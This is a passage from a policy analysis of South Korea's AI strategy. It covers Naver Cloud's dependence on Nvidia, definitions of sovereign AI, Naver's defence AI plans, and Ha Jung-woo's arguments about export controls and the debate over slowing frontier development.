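| 30 October | ZDNet Korea | Still improving its from-scratch model and adding parameters |
| 9 November | Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia vice president | Combines Nemotron technology, software and datasets with Korean data |

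"Based on" could mean that Naver Cloud copies Nvidia's design and training recipe but starts from fresh weights, as the June post describes. It could also mean that Naver Cloud further trains Nvidia's finished weights, which is the more natural reading of NAVER's July wording. The first method would satisfy the rule that Naver Cloud broke in January, while the second would break it again on a much larger scale, because the borrowed part would be the language model itself.

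Size doesn't settle the matter, because either method could produce models with similar parameter counts. 현 (2026), in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported that the next HyperCLOVA X would have 500 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion.

Cohen's account also suggests a wider exchange than Naver Cloud had described. 권 reported in November that members share training data, tasks and practice environments as well as code. In June, an anonymous industry source had warned ZDNet Korea that Naver's ability to build its own models could weaken, and had asked who would own the weights if Naver trained with Nvidia's models. Naver Cloud has answered the ownership question, at least formally. Whether its ability to build models weakens depends on how much of the training its engineers keep doing themselves.

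The science ministry evidently still trusts those engineers, because in September 2026 it chose Naver Cloud to lead the development of a foundation model for cybersecurity. The company will build on HyperCLOVA X and on EXAONE, the model family from LG, which had won the January round. It plans one version for attack and one for defence, ZDNet Korea reported.

### Bae Sung-jun's four layers

Bae Sung-jun, an executive at Naver Cloud, offered a new definition on 6 October 2026 at a forum in Seoul on the geopolitics of data centres. He called sovereign AI the ability to build, operate and change the whole system by domestic decision. Using foreign chips or models is compatible with that, he said, as long as people in the country decide where data sits, which security rules apply, and who may alter a service's price or functions. 최 reported the speech, in which Bae divided AI infrastructure into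 four layers:

| Layer | Bae's view | Naver's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Every country depends heavily on Nvidia's supply chain | Buys from Nvidia |
| Data centres | A country can build them if it has land, power and money | Owns large centres in Chuncheon and Sejong |
| Cloud | Needs long operating experience and must stay in domestic hands | Its main business |
| Models and services | Good open models make foreign ones a reasonable choice | Trains HyperCLOVA X and draws on Nvidia's technology |

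Bae thought the cloud layer mattered most. A cloud provider has to divide machines among many customers, keep them secure and recover from failures, and he said nobody can buy that experience quickly. South Korea is unusual in having several domestic providers, but foreign companies held 62.1% of its market for rented computing in 2021. He therefore wanted the government to be a steady customer, with subscriptions and contracts lasting several years. Public bodies have moved only 42.4% of their systems to the cloud, against a target of 100% by 2030, and the interior ministry's budget for the work fell from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion in 2026.

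He is right that virtually no country can supply all four layers from domestic technology and capital, so almost no country would count as sovereign under a definition that required it. Even the teams that passed in January train on graphics processors that the government leases for them. Bae's definition also gives a public body a practical way to compare suppliers, by asking who can switch a service off or change it without permission.

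A Korean ministry that runs a foreign open model on Naver's cloud can keep its data at home, train the model further on its own documents and go on using it even if the developer disappears. But if the developer stops publishing new versions, the ministry will eventually need someone in South Korea who can train a successor. That skill takes years of practice, just as running a cloud does. Bae's best argument for protecting domestic cloud companies therefore supports protecting domestic model-building equally well, but he applied it only to the cloud.

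His definition also suits his employer, because Naver Cloud sells the layer he called indispensable and his proposals would bring it public contracts. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X* had earlier described sovereign AI as something a country or company must "fully own and control". Bae kept the requirement of control but dropped ownership, after Naver had lost a contest over what it owned and joined Nvidia's alliance. His definition is closer to Kim's, since Kim had also stressed infrastructure.

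Bae also warned about "neoclouds", companies that buy processors in bulk and rent them out. He said they are exposed to long purchase contracts, a few large customers and debt, so a country that relies on them takes on their financial risks. Naver's AI factory has some of the same exposure, because its equipment is leased and its first big customer is an American company.

His definition is a better guide than the ministry's for buying AI services. The ministry's is better for deciding which companies should get public help learning to build models, because a country that never trains models loses the power to "build" that Bae himself included.

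### Defence and human control

Naver Cloud sets a stricter standard when it sells to the armed forces. In its June account of SEED 4B, it argued that the military can adopt a model with confidence only if the supplier built it with its own technology. The company designed SEED 4B partly for drones and tactical vehicles, which have little computing power and may have no network connection. It wants AI agents in use throughout the armed forces by 2030, according to *국방 AX 힘 싣는 네이버클라우드…"2030년 전군 AI 에이전트 확산"* (한, 2026). *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles* (Chiang, 2026) reported that by August the company had a dedicated defence team and was sending engineers to work on military systems.

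The armed forces could install an open foreign model on a closed network, and its developer could not switch it off, so isolation from outside networks does not by itself require a home-built model. The need to inspect a model is a better reason to build one at home. Naver Cloud says the military may need to check whether a particular version of a model complies with the rules of engagement, and that this requires being able to reproduce the exact data behind it. A user of a foreign model can do that only if the developer has published everything, as Nvidia says it does for Nemotron and many developers do not.

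In his welcome speech at Naver Cloud's defence seminar on 18 September 2026, Kim said the company's AI and software should help strengthen the country's defence. He hoped that what it built would spread beyond South Korea. The seminar's best-known line, that sovereignty in defence is a condition of survival and not a choice, came from Yoo Kyung-beom, who runs the defence business.

Yoo also said Naver Cloud would handle secret data by first training a "half-finished" model on public data and unclassified military data. Engineers would then take the model and their tools inside the military's closed network and finish the training on classified material. The military would keep control of the secrets and the finished model, while Naver Cloud could do the early work at commercial speed. Yoo proposed starting with logistics, education and administration, where data exists and results are easy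 to measure. He also wanted the military to subscribe instead of making one-off purchases. Under a subscription, it would own its data but still depend on Naver Cloud for improvements.

Sung spoke about how to make autonomous weapons more intelligent. He showed the drone-steering simulation and said this was already happening. His team was also testing on real aircraft, and he thought the tests were going well. 최 reported that Sung expected great changes within months or a year or two. Sung did not disclose the type of aircraft, who was running the tests or when they would finish.

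He also urged the military to think of its forces as a "network of intelligence". He said one clever person does not transform an army, so the military should get the parts working together before improving each one. His example was an AI that combines drone video, satellite images and radar into one picture, which staff now assemble by hand.

A colleague, Lee So-eun, made the clearest promise about human control. She demonstrated a system for command posts that gathers reports of an artillery attack, proposes several responses and shows the evidence for each. She said the commander, not AI, always chooses the response. Another executive, Park Jong-geon, said the military would test and approve every new model before using it. ZDNet Korea reported both statements.

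Neither outlet reported Kim or Sung saying whether a person must approve each use of force, whether a drone may select its own target, or how an operator could stop one. Sung described only steering drones, not firing from them. But Lee's promise covers a commander who has time to compare plans at a desk, while Park's design lets approved models in the field keep working after communications fail, when a drone cannot receive anyone's approval. Naver Cloud would have to decide beforehand what a drone may do on its own, and Sung's timetable leaves a year or two at most for that decision.

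## Ha Jung-woo's move to government and his case for Korean frontier AI

Ha Jung-woo has argued for Korean-built AI both as a Naver researcher and as a government official. While at Naver, he co-wrote *AI War* (2023) with the technology writer Han Sang-ki, about South Korea's place in global AI competition. The 2024 HyperCLOVA X technical report, on which he advised, stressed local language and norms. In government he has focused more on access to the best AI, and since June 2026 he has had a real example of a country cutting off that access.

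### Two government posts and a lost election

President Lee Jae Myung made Ha his first senior secretary for AI policy and future planning in June 2025. Ha led the early policy design and the launch of the National AI Strategy Council, according to *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져"* (최 and 안, 2026). The presidential office was reluctant to lose him, Han reported, but he left after ten months because leaders of the ruling Democratic Party had repeatedly asked him to stand in Buk-A, a constituency in his home city of Busan. They wanted a well-known technocrat to run against Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister standing as an independent. Ha led the early polls but lost the 3 June election by 1,382 votes, with 41.26% to his opponent's 42.96%.

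His candidacy also left a gap in the government. Lim Mun-yeong, the council's vice chairman, had resigned to run in a by-election too, so both of the top AI posts were empty for months. In early August, 박 (2026) reported in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* that people in industry and universities were increasingly worried about the vacancies. Ha later said that urgent work had not moved fast enough during this period, though he credited the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, with keeping the council going. The president nominated Ha as standing vice chairman on 30 August, and he started the next day.

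Three people now share most of the work on AI policy:

| Post | Holder | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Senior presidential secretary for AI | Lee Hae-min, formerly of Google and then a member of parliament | Plans priorities for the president and helps ministries coordinate; also covers biotechnology, climate technology and energy |
| Standing vice chairman of the council | Ha, formerly of Naver | Brings ministers and outside experts together, settles disputes between ministries and checks progress |
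| Science minister | Bae, formerly head of LG AI Research | Runs the main programmes, including the national foundation model project |

Ha sees his new job at the council as more practical than his earlier one in the presidential secretary's office. He calls the office a staff organisation and the council an executing one. Jang, who sees the council's role as strategy, warns that it could duplicate the science ministry's work if it gets involved in individual programmes.

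Ha told reporters that the council had two ways to get ministries to act. The government's evaluation of each ministry now includes AI, so a ministry that neglects its AI tasks risks a worse result. The council also advises on the importance of each AI item in the budget, although the Ministry of Planning and Budget still draws up the budget. Neither power lets Ha give ministries orders or spend money himself, so he has to persuade them. It presumably helps that the president chairs the council.

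When reporters asked for the council's main achievement so far, Ha named the national AI action plan, which gives each ministry tasks and lets the council track them. He also said the government had obtained many graphics processors, though not yet enough. Supply may be only part of the problem. On 1 October, ZDNet Korea reported a claim that 70% of government-supported processors were running at less than half their capacity.

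A panel of experts was broadly favourable about the government's first year and judged that its AI policies had prepared the country well, according to 박 (2026), in *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*. The panel wanted the benefits to reach smaller companies as well as the big groups and memory-chip makers. Ha can take some of the credit for designing the policies, and the science ministry did much of the work of carrying them out.

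### Export controls and the case for building at home

Ha set out his main argument at his first press conference as vice chairman, on 31 August 2026. It has three steps:

1. Another country can cut off access to the most capable AI models.
2. Unequal access to those models leads to unequal competitiveness in almost every industry.
3. South Korea must therefore be able to build competitive frontier models itself.

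His example was Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities made by the American company Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disputed the reasoning but withdrew the models.

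Some American companies got Mythos back on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The cut-off had lasted only 18 days and had been over for two months when Ha cited it. It still supports his claim that access is insecure, because Washington acted within days of the release and American companies were the first to regain access. Ha thinks such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He expects them to become more likely as models get better at hacking, which makes sense, since security was the reason for the June order.

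It is less certain that unequal access would lead to unequal industries. Ha's argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where being a few months behind can matter a great deal. A bank defending its systems against attackers who have the newest model could be in serious trouble. An earlier Mythos model had found a software flaw that people had missed for 27 years, and the council responded by working on a permanent system for reporting and fixing such flaws. In most other industries, the damage would depend on how long the block lasted and how good the next-best model was. A shipyard, for example, will hardly notice if it has to go back to a slightly older model for 18 days.

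Ha does not think foreign open models are enough, because a country that relies on them has no fallback if developers keep their best models closed. He accepted that anyone who does think they are enough has no reason to want Korean frontier AI. Open models are the obvious alternative to building at home, since a company can keep running one it has downloaded. A Korean model would therefore solve the problem of closed models only if it were better than the best foreign model Koreans could still download. Until then, its main value is as insurance, because building it keeps the skill of training large models in the country.

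A home-built model would not end South Korea's dependence on American technology either, since Korean developers train on Nvidia's processors. Ha acknowledged this, saying that relying entirely on one company was a risk in itself and that he wanted more suppliers, including Korean AI chipmakers. His position is more cautious than that of Naver, which relies heavily on Nvidia.

South Korea also has bargaining power because Samsung and SK Hynix make around 70% of the memory chips that AI processors use, according to The News International's *South Korea picks former Naver CEO to lead its AI transformation* (2026). Ha often speaks of making the country an irreplaceable part of the global AI supply chain. That could protect access to foreign models more cheaply than matching them would, because the United States would have to consider its own chip supply before cutting South Korea off. The two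 approaches are compatible, and Ha is pursuing both. *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee, 2026) reports that he met Apple, Amazon Web Services, Qualcomm and other American companies in Seoul on 25 November to discuss cooperation.

### Doubts about the national project

Ha supports the aim of the national foundation model project but not the way it has worked. Motif Technologies, a Korean AI company, had lost its place in the project, which left three teams, and had objected to the result. When reporters raised this, Ha declined to say whether any company had done well or badly. He said the government should check whether the project still served its original purpose and whether its format was still a good way to close the gap with the leading models. He wanted the project to produce excellent technology and a way to bring that technology into Korean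 industry.

A week later he said more directly that both rounds of evaluation had shortcomings, and that experts from the ministry and the council should improve the methods, the criteria and the way the project runs (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*). Ha has not yet said which criteria he would change. He also left open whether a separate frontier project should follow, saying that the science ministry had to produce a plan first. By mid-September Bae was promising to prepare one.

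Some of this criticism applies to Ha himself, because he was the president's AI secretary when the ministry ran the first evaluation in January 2026. To his credit, his involvement didn't lead him to defend the project.

Ha also wants Korean AI to manage eventually without government money. He believes that only the United States and China could leave AI competition to private companies, and that even they support theirs. In other countries, he says, the government should provide laws, institutions and budgets while companies do the research and invest in it. He sees "AI for All", a government programme to widen access to AI, as the first step towards ending the need for state funding. People would use Korean assistants and agents, developers would use the resulting data to train better models, and those models would attract more users. Once enough people were willing to pay, the state could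 "fade out".

But foreign companies can improve their products in the same way, and the largest start with many more users. South Koreans would have to prefer the domestic service even after the subsidy ended. Ha would also need to explain what consent users give before developers train on their conversations, which matters more when the state is encouraging everyone to take part. He recognises that the home market may be too small, since he wants the system to work abroad too.

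He said at the same event that he wanted South Korea to use its new data centres to export "intelligence", meaning models, applications and robot control that run on Korean infrastructure. He did not want them used for a rental business. Two months later his former employer announced its contract to supply computing power to an American company, which is much closer to rental than to the exports Ha wants. He may have to accept some rental, because the income can pay for data centres that Korean models don't yet fill.

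### The seminar on pacing

Pacing means slowing the development of frontier AI to gain time to make it safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it on 12 September 2026 in an essay that 전자신문's *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026) credits with starting the debate. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with the general direction.

Bae rejected the idea for South Korea four days later. In a post reported by 안 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*, he wrote that the country could not afford to slow down, and that a country trying to catch up was in a completely different position from one already ahead. He proposed "speed responsibility" instead of speed control, meaning rapid development with working brakes. The National AI Strategy Council took up the phrase at a seminar on 1 October, which about 70 people attended, including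 officials from the science ministry and staff of the national AI Safety Institute.

Ha spoke by video. He accepted that the risks were growing and that safeguards and testing had to improve, but he wanted South Korea to build frontier models and safety skills at the same time. He also argued that the country would have a say in international rules only if it could make good AI itself. The other speakers broadly agreed with him about speed but differed on what was missing:

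| Speaker | View |
|---|---|
| Lee Won-tae, chair of the council's security committee | South Korea must quickly acquire frontier, safety, security and control capabilities together |
| Sung Kim, chief executive of Upstage and former head of Naver's Clova AI | Slowing down at home would make the gap with foreign companies permanent; reach self-improving AI first, then consider pacing |
| Choi Dae-seon, Soongsil University | Present rules sort AI by its use or by computing power, which is not enough for general and unpredictable frontier models |
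| Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence | South Korea needs its own ability to evaluate and control models, as well as international cooperation |

Kim's order of events is the hardest to defend. AI that improves itself could outgrow the tests its developers designed for an earlier version, so safeguards are most useful before that stage, not after it. Kim also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Upstage has competed in the national project.

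The speakers had a good case against South Korea slowing down alone, which would do little for global safety while others carried on. But the best argument for pacing is about the developers at the frontier, whose models are advancing faster than anyone can test them. *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'* (안, 최 and 서, 2026) quotes Lee Jung-soo, head of the language-data company Flitto, as saying that verification had fallen far behind development because companies had put performance first. He said any time gained should go into better data, safety and testing. South Korea could benefit if the leaders did slow down, and Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University thought it might be a chance to narrow the gap.

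Every country behind the leaders can use Bae's argument, however, and the leaders can then cite those countries as a reason not to slow down. South Korea could keep building without adding to that problem if it announced in advance which dangerous abilities would make it pause and what tests a model would have to pass before work resumed. Naver and the other signatories made a similar promise at the Seoul summit in 2024, but "speed responsibility" does not yet include such a stopping point.

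The two halves of Ha's plan are also not advancing together. Three days before the seminar, ZDNet Korea reported that South Korea had only six people working on AI safety evaluation. *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”* (박, 2026) reports that the council wants testing and control to speed up even more than development. That is the right priority, but it would take far more staff.

Ha's claim about influence is partly right. Someone at a Korean AI developer told 안, 최 and 서 that if the leading American labs write the safety standards, those standards could become a barrier to companies trying to catch up. A country that understands frontier models from building them is better able to object. But South Korea hosted the 2024 summit while Naver's best model still trailed GPT-4 in English. It is also trying to build the capacity to test other countries' models, which requires skilled evaluators and access to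 those models more than a frontier model of its own.

Ha told the seminar that the national project had raised South Korea to about third in the world in frontier AI. *하정우 부위원장 "AI 속도 늦추기보다 개발·평가 역량 함께 키워야"* (김, 2026) reports the claim but gives no benchmark to support it. The council was more modest, describing South Korea as chasing the United States and China while competing with a group of countries around third place. Choi Byung-ho, also of Korea University, said in September that Korean models were not yet capable enough to escape control and steal or destroy something. South Korea could be third and still be far behind the top two, and that distance matters more to Ha's argument than the rank, because a company that loses access to Mythos needs a replacement that is nearly as good.

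### The "revolving door" and two former Naver executives

The opposition attacked Ha's return before it happened. On 20 June, when he was the favourite for the council post, the conservative People Power Party told the president to withdraw the "revolving-door" appointment. Its chief spokesman, Park Sung-hoon, said that bringing Ha back about two weeks after voters had rejected him showed contempt for them, and asked whether elections were a career-management programme for the president's aides. He also accused the Democratic Party of hypocrisy, because it had once condemned other governments for the same thing, and said that some Democratic Party members disliked the timing, 박 reported.

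By "revolving door", Park meant that the president kept giving jobs to the same loyal people, not the usual English sense of people moving between an industry and the government that oversees it. The complaint has some force, because Ha left an important post for an election, both senior AI posts then stayed empty for months, and he came back at ministerial rank. The president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, replied that Ha was a recognised expert who had helped launch the council and knew its work. 김 (2026) reported in *하정우·이해민 AI 새 라인업에 업계 "AI 강국 도약할 리더십 갖췄다"* that people in industry and universities also welcomed the appointment. Ha said at his first press conference that the council now had to produce results people could feel, according to Jie (2026) in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*. Good results would justify choosing Ha, but they wouldn't answer the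 objection to leaving the post empty.

The best evidence so far suggests that Ha did not favour Naver, or could not. The science ministry removed Naver Cloud from the national project in January 2026, while Ha was the president's AI secretary, even though the company's total score was among the top four. In September, soon after his return, the ministry chose Naver Cloud to lead the cybersecurity model. The ministry made both decisions, so neither is strong evidence about Ha's own conduct. His wider policies, such as faster permits for data centres, would help Naver's Korean competitors as well as Naver.

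Bae has such ties too. He used to run LG AI Research, and his ministry ran the evaluation in which LG came first. Outside experts and users did much of the scoring, which gives some protection against bias. A country with few experts in large models will often have to recruit from the companies that build the models, but it can still require those recruits to give up shares and stay out of decisions about their former employers.

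Han Seong-sook, who ran Naver before Choi Soo-yeon, has risen higher in government than Ha. She joined the cabinet in 2025 as minister for small businesses and startups, and the president nominated her as prime minister on 7 June 2026. Kang said her knowledge of technology and her work with small companies would help spread AI's benefits through the economy. Parliament approved her on 30 June with 166 votes in favour and one invalid ballot, and the People Power Party boycotted the vote, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean National Assembly approves Han Seong-sook as new PM* (2026). She became prime minister in July, the second woman to hold the office.

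Han left the top job at Naver in 2022, before the company launched HyperCLOVA X, so her link to its current AI business is weaker than Ha's. His risk of a conflict of interest is more immediate because he wants the council's experts to help rewrite the evaluation criteria for Korean frontier models, and Naver Cloud could enter any project that follows. Ha would be wise to let people who have never worked for an applicant decide who qualifies.
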